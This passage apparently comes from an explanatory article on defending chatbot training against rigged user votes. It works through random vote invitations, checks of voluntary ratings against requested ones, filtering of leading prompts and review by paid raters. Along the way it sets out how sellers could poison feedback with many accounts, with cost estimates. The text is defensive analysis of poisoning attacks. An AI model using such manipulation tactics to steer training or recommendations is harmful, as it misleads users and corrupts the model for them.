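A company can also prevent users from choosing when to vote by accepting votes only from users it invites at random. Suppose 10,000 honest users ask the product question, the company invites 1% of users, and one in five of those invited votes. This gives about 20 honest votes. The seller's 20 accounts have an 18% chance of getting even one invitation, and the seller would need about 2,000 accounts to expect 20. The company should select accounts at random rather than conversations, because otherwise one account could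 ask repeatedly until it was invited.

Random invitations work less well for rare questions. If only 1,000 people asked about the product, the company would get about two votes. It could invite more people, but that would also let in more of the seller's accounts.

X's approach keeps the voluntary ratings and checks them against the requested ones. On the product question, a result of 40% from 20 requested votes would have a standard error of 11 points, so a voluntary result of 70% would look suspicious. With five requested votes, the standard error would be 22 points, and the 30-point gap could easily be chance.

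Ignoring votes on prompts that dictate the answer would hinder the attack in the MIT experiment. Attackers could still ask ordinary shopping questions and approve the answers they want, but this would be slower. If the chatbot recommends the product they are promoting in 10% of its answers, they would have to ask about 200 questions to find 20 answers to approve.

The safest approach may be to keep votes out of training and use them only to find answers that need review. A cluster of thumbs-down votes can show where a model is failing. Paid raters can then judge those answers under written instructions, and only their judgments would train the model. This fits the BlenderBot 3x results, where paid labels were more useful than a much larger number of user votes.

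A group could still influence which answers the raters examine, for example by voting down every answer that names a rival. But those votes would change the model only if the raters agreed. To judge an answer about a vacuum cleaner, the raters would need independent product tests or data on returns, because they couldn't learn how well the machine cleans from the chatbot's answer.
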